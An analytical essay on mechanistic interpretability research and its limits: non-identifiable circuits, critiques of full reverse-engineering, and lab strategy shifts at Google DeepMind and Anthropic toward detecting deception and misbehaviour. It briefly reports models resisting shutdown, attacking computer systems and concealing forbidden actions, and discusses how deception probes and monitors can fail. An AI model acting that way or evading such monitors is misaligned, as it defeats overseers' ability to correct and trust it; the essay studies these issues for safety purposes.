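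One researcher disables B, keeps S and A, and gets the right output every time. When the researcher disables S and A instead, the network always outputs 0, even when only one switch is on. The circuit of S and A passes both causal tests, so the researcher concludes that the network counts the switches that are on and cancels the count if both are. Another researcher finds that S and B pass the same tests and concludes that the network cancels the count if the switches match. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is right, because each circuit has two components and fails if either is removed.

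Suppose an engineer wants the network to output 2 when both switches are on. The engineer follows the first explanation and removes A, but the output doesn't change because B still cancels the count.

Statisticians call a problem non-identifiable when the evidence can't single out one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the criteria researchers apply to their explanations guarantee a unique one. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms matched the network's responses to interventions, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

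These results prove that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. They don't prove that all such explanations are equally good, or that no further test could tell them apart. In the switch example, removing A and B separately and then together would show that each is a backup for the other. That takes little work with three components, which have only eight possible combinations, but forty components have about a trillion.

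An explanation also doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Both accounts of the switches predict every output correctly, which is all someone monitoring the network needs. The engineer needs more than correct predictions, and so does anyone who has to explain publicly why a model did something.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) looks at that last case. It varied seven choices researchers must make when measuring a circuit, using only options a competent researcher could defend, and traced the effect through to a statement for a regulator. The evidence changed with the choices. The circuits also weren't functionally interchangeable, so they can't be dismissed as different descriptions of one mechanism. Two honest analysts could therefore file conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. Miller and colleagues had already found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly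 insignificant details of the method.

### Is there a short description to find?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the search for a complete mechanism is misguided. They write in AI Frontiers that a leading model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, or less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. If it could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

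Any summary of an AI model has to leave something out. In "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability", Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott expect it to leave out rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They would rather find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns directly.

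The argument about size is convincing against a short explanation of an entire model, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. Such an explanation can be much smaller than the model, as the 11-neuron circuit for "eat" was. A long explanation could also be useful if software could search it, even if no person could read it all. The proposed alternative has the same checking problem. A direction for honesty is close to what a deception probe is trained to detect, and such probes have failed on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

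Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". That judgment was harsh then and is harder to defend now that Anthropic has used internal tools to trace a fault to its training data. But the investigators got a lead from the tool and learned little about the mechanism, so the case does little to support the goal that Hendrycks and Hiscott were attacking.

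### Can interpretability rule out deception?

In 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he no longer thought interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He had reasoned that a deceptive model can output whatever people want to hear, but that its internal processing should be much harder to fake. He came to think that people had noticed the deep flaws in judging a model by its behaviour but had failed to hold interpretability to the same standard.

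The main difficulty he sees is proving a negative. Showing that a model has no signs of deception is harder than finding some, because it means ruling them out everywhere, including in whatever the tools fail to reproduce. It isn't clear whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, or even 99.99%.

One reply is that if researchers really understood 99.9% of a model, developers could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Nanda disagreed, at least for what researchers currently call understanding. An SAE's features may not mean quite what their labels suggest, and their exact strengths can carry information that nobody has interpreted. He allowed that a stricter definition of understanding might answer this objection, but his main concern was whether anyone could meet that standard. Current tools are nowhere near good enough. For example, the transcoder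 substitutes for an 18-layer model matched it on only half of the test prompts.

Nanda concludes that neither approach is likely to be highly reliable for an AI far more intelligent than people. As a rough standard for high reliability, he suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems worked on the problem, since they could do things people can't, such as inspecting every feature of an SAE in detail.

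He still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because it may catch what other methods miss. It adds less the more its errors overlap with theirs. The case for layers is sensible, but few researchers have measured this overlap for real monitors.

### Google DeepMind turns to measurable tasks

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measure progress with "proxy tasks", which have clear results and stand in for goals that researchers can't test yet. For example, explaining why Gemini resisted shutdown is a reasonable proxy for telling dangerous behaviour from harmless confusion in future models.

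Their experience with SAEs was a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and tracked how well they balanced reconstruction error against sparsity. That balance improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be for an SAE to be good enough for a given purpose. The team learned much more once it tested SAEs on tasks and compared them with simpler methods. It now regards them as useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field had put into them.

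The team also recommends starting with the methods that take the least effort, such as reading the chain of thought, changing the prompt, steering and probes. It advises people who explore without a proxy task to set a limit of about two weeks, then check whether they have found anything that helps with a real task. Nanda opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the announcement, with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that work, subtracting a few directions revealed misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and researchers didn't have to reverse-engineer the model to do it.

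Critics worry that a proxy task can stop tracking the real goal without anyone noticing. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and fail on a model that lies strategically. They tell researchers to keep looking for ways their own proxies could mislead them. One critic replied that they hadn't specified who should look, when or how. I think this objection is more serious, because the people best placed to notice that a task has drifted are those whose results depend on it.

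Other critics think the approach will produce few breakthroughs. They say Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have been held back if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may lead to the most important discoveries and want part of the field to continue with it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

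### The case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Writing in a personal capacity, he called reports of its death "greatly exaggerated". In his view, understanding a model's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, as it does in debugging software. He also pointed to steady progress towards simpler circuits that pass stricter tests, including his own work on models with sparse connections. Sceptics reply that a large reward for success is a poor reason to attempt something that is probably impossible.

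Gao's approach changes the question somewhat. Instead of finding a readable description of an existing model, developers could train models that are readable to begin with. Korznikov and colleagues offer some evidence on the cost. Across 35 small models, they found that prediction error followed a simple formula:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream, and K is the number of neurons it keeps active. By this formula, a model can go from 64 active neurons to 8 without losing accuracy if its MLP also becomes about 2.3 times as wide. But the main sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as an ordinary model to predict text equally well. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for models thousands of times larger, and a developer would have to accept the extra cost while competitors did not.

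Existing models may also be easier to interpret than researchers assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reviews two posts in which Goodfire argues that neurons are already fairly clean units. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, and that most neurons had a single identifiable function. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many transcoder features are near copies of neurons.

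But as testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether this applies to their unpublished designs. Reverse-engineering was originally meant to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and a 2.9% average increase in loss could conceal much larger errors on unusual inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott raised the same worry about summaries. Companies are still interested in the ambitious approach. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata.

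### Anthropic's change of direction and its 2027 goal

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known supporter of full reverse-engineering, and produced much of the work on SAEs and attribution graphs. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team too had changed course over the past year. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It will continue some basic research on how models think and generalise.

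Lindsey gives more weight to urgency than DeepMind did. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so reading the chain of thought may reveal less in future. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. But Lindsey's team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and has had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production.

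The two teams have reached similar positions but work somewhat differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey prefers to explore a strange behaviour freely and uses measurable tasks mainly to check the result at the end. DeepMind wants most researchers to choose the task much earlier.

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. AI Frontiers recounts that he was also optimistic about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Researchers can give up full understanding as their main aim and still pursue the 2027 goal, because a tool can detect a problem without explaining how it arose. But with 2027 less than a month away, Lindsey writes that the tools that translate activations aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

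Anthropic would also struggle to show that it had reached the goal. To know that a tool detects most problems, auditors would need to know how many problems a model has, including those nobody has found. They can count how many planted problems a tool catches, but that gives a detection rate only for problems like the ones they thought to plant.
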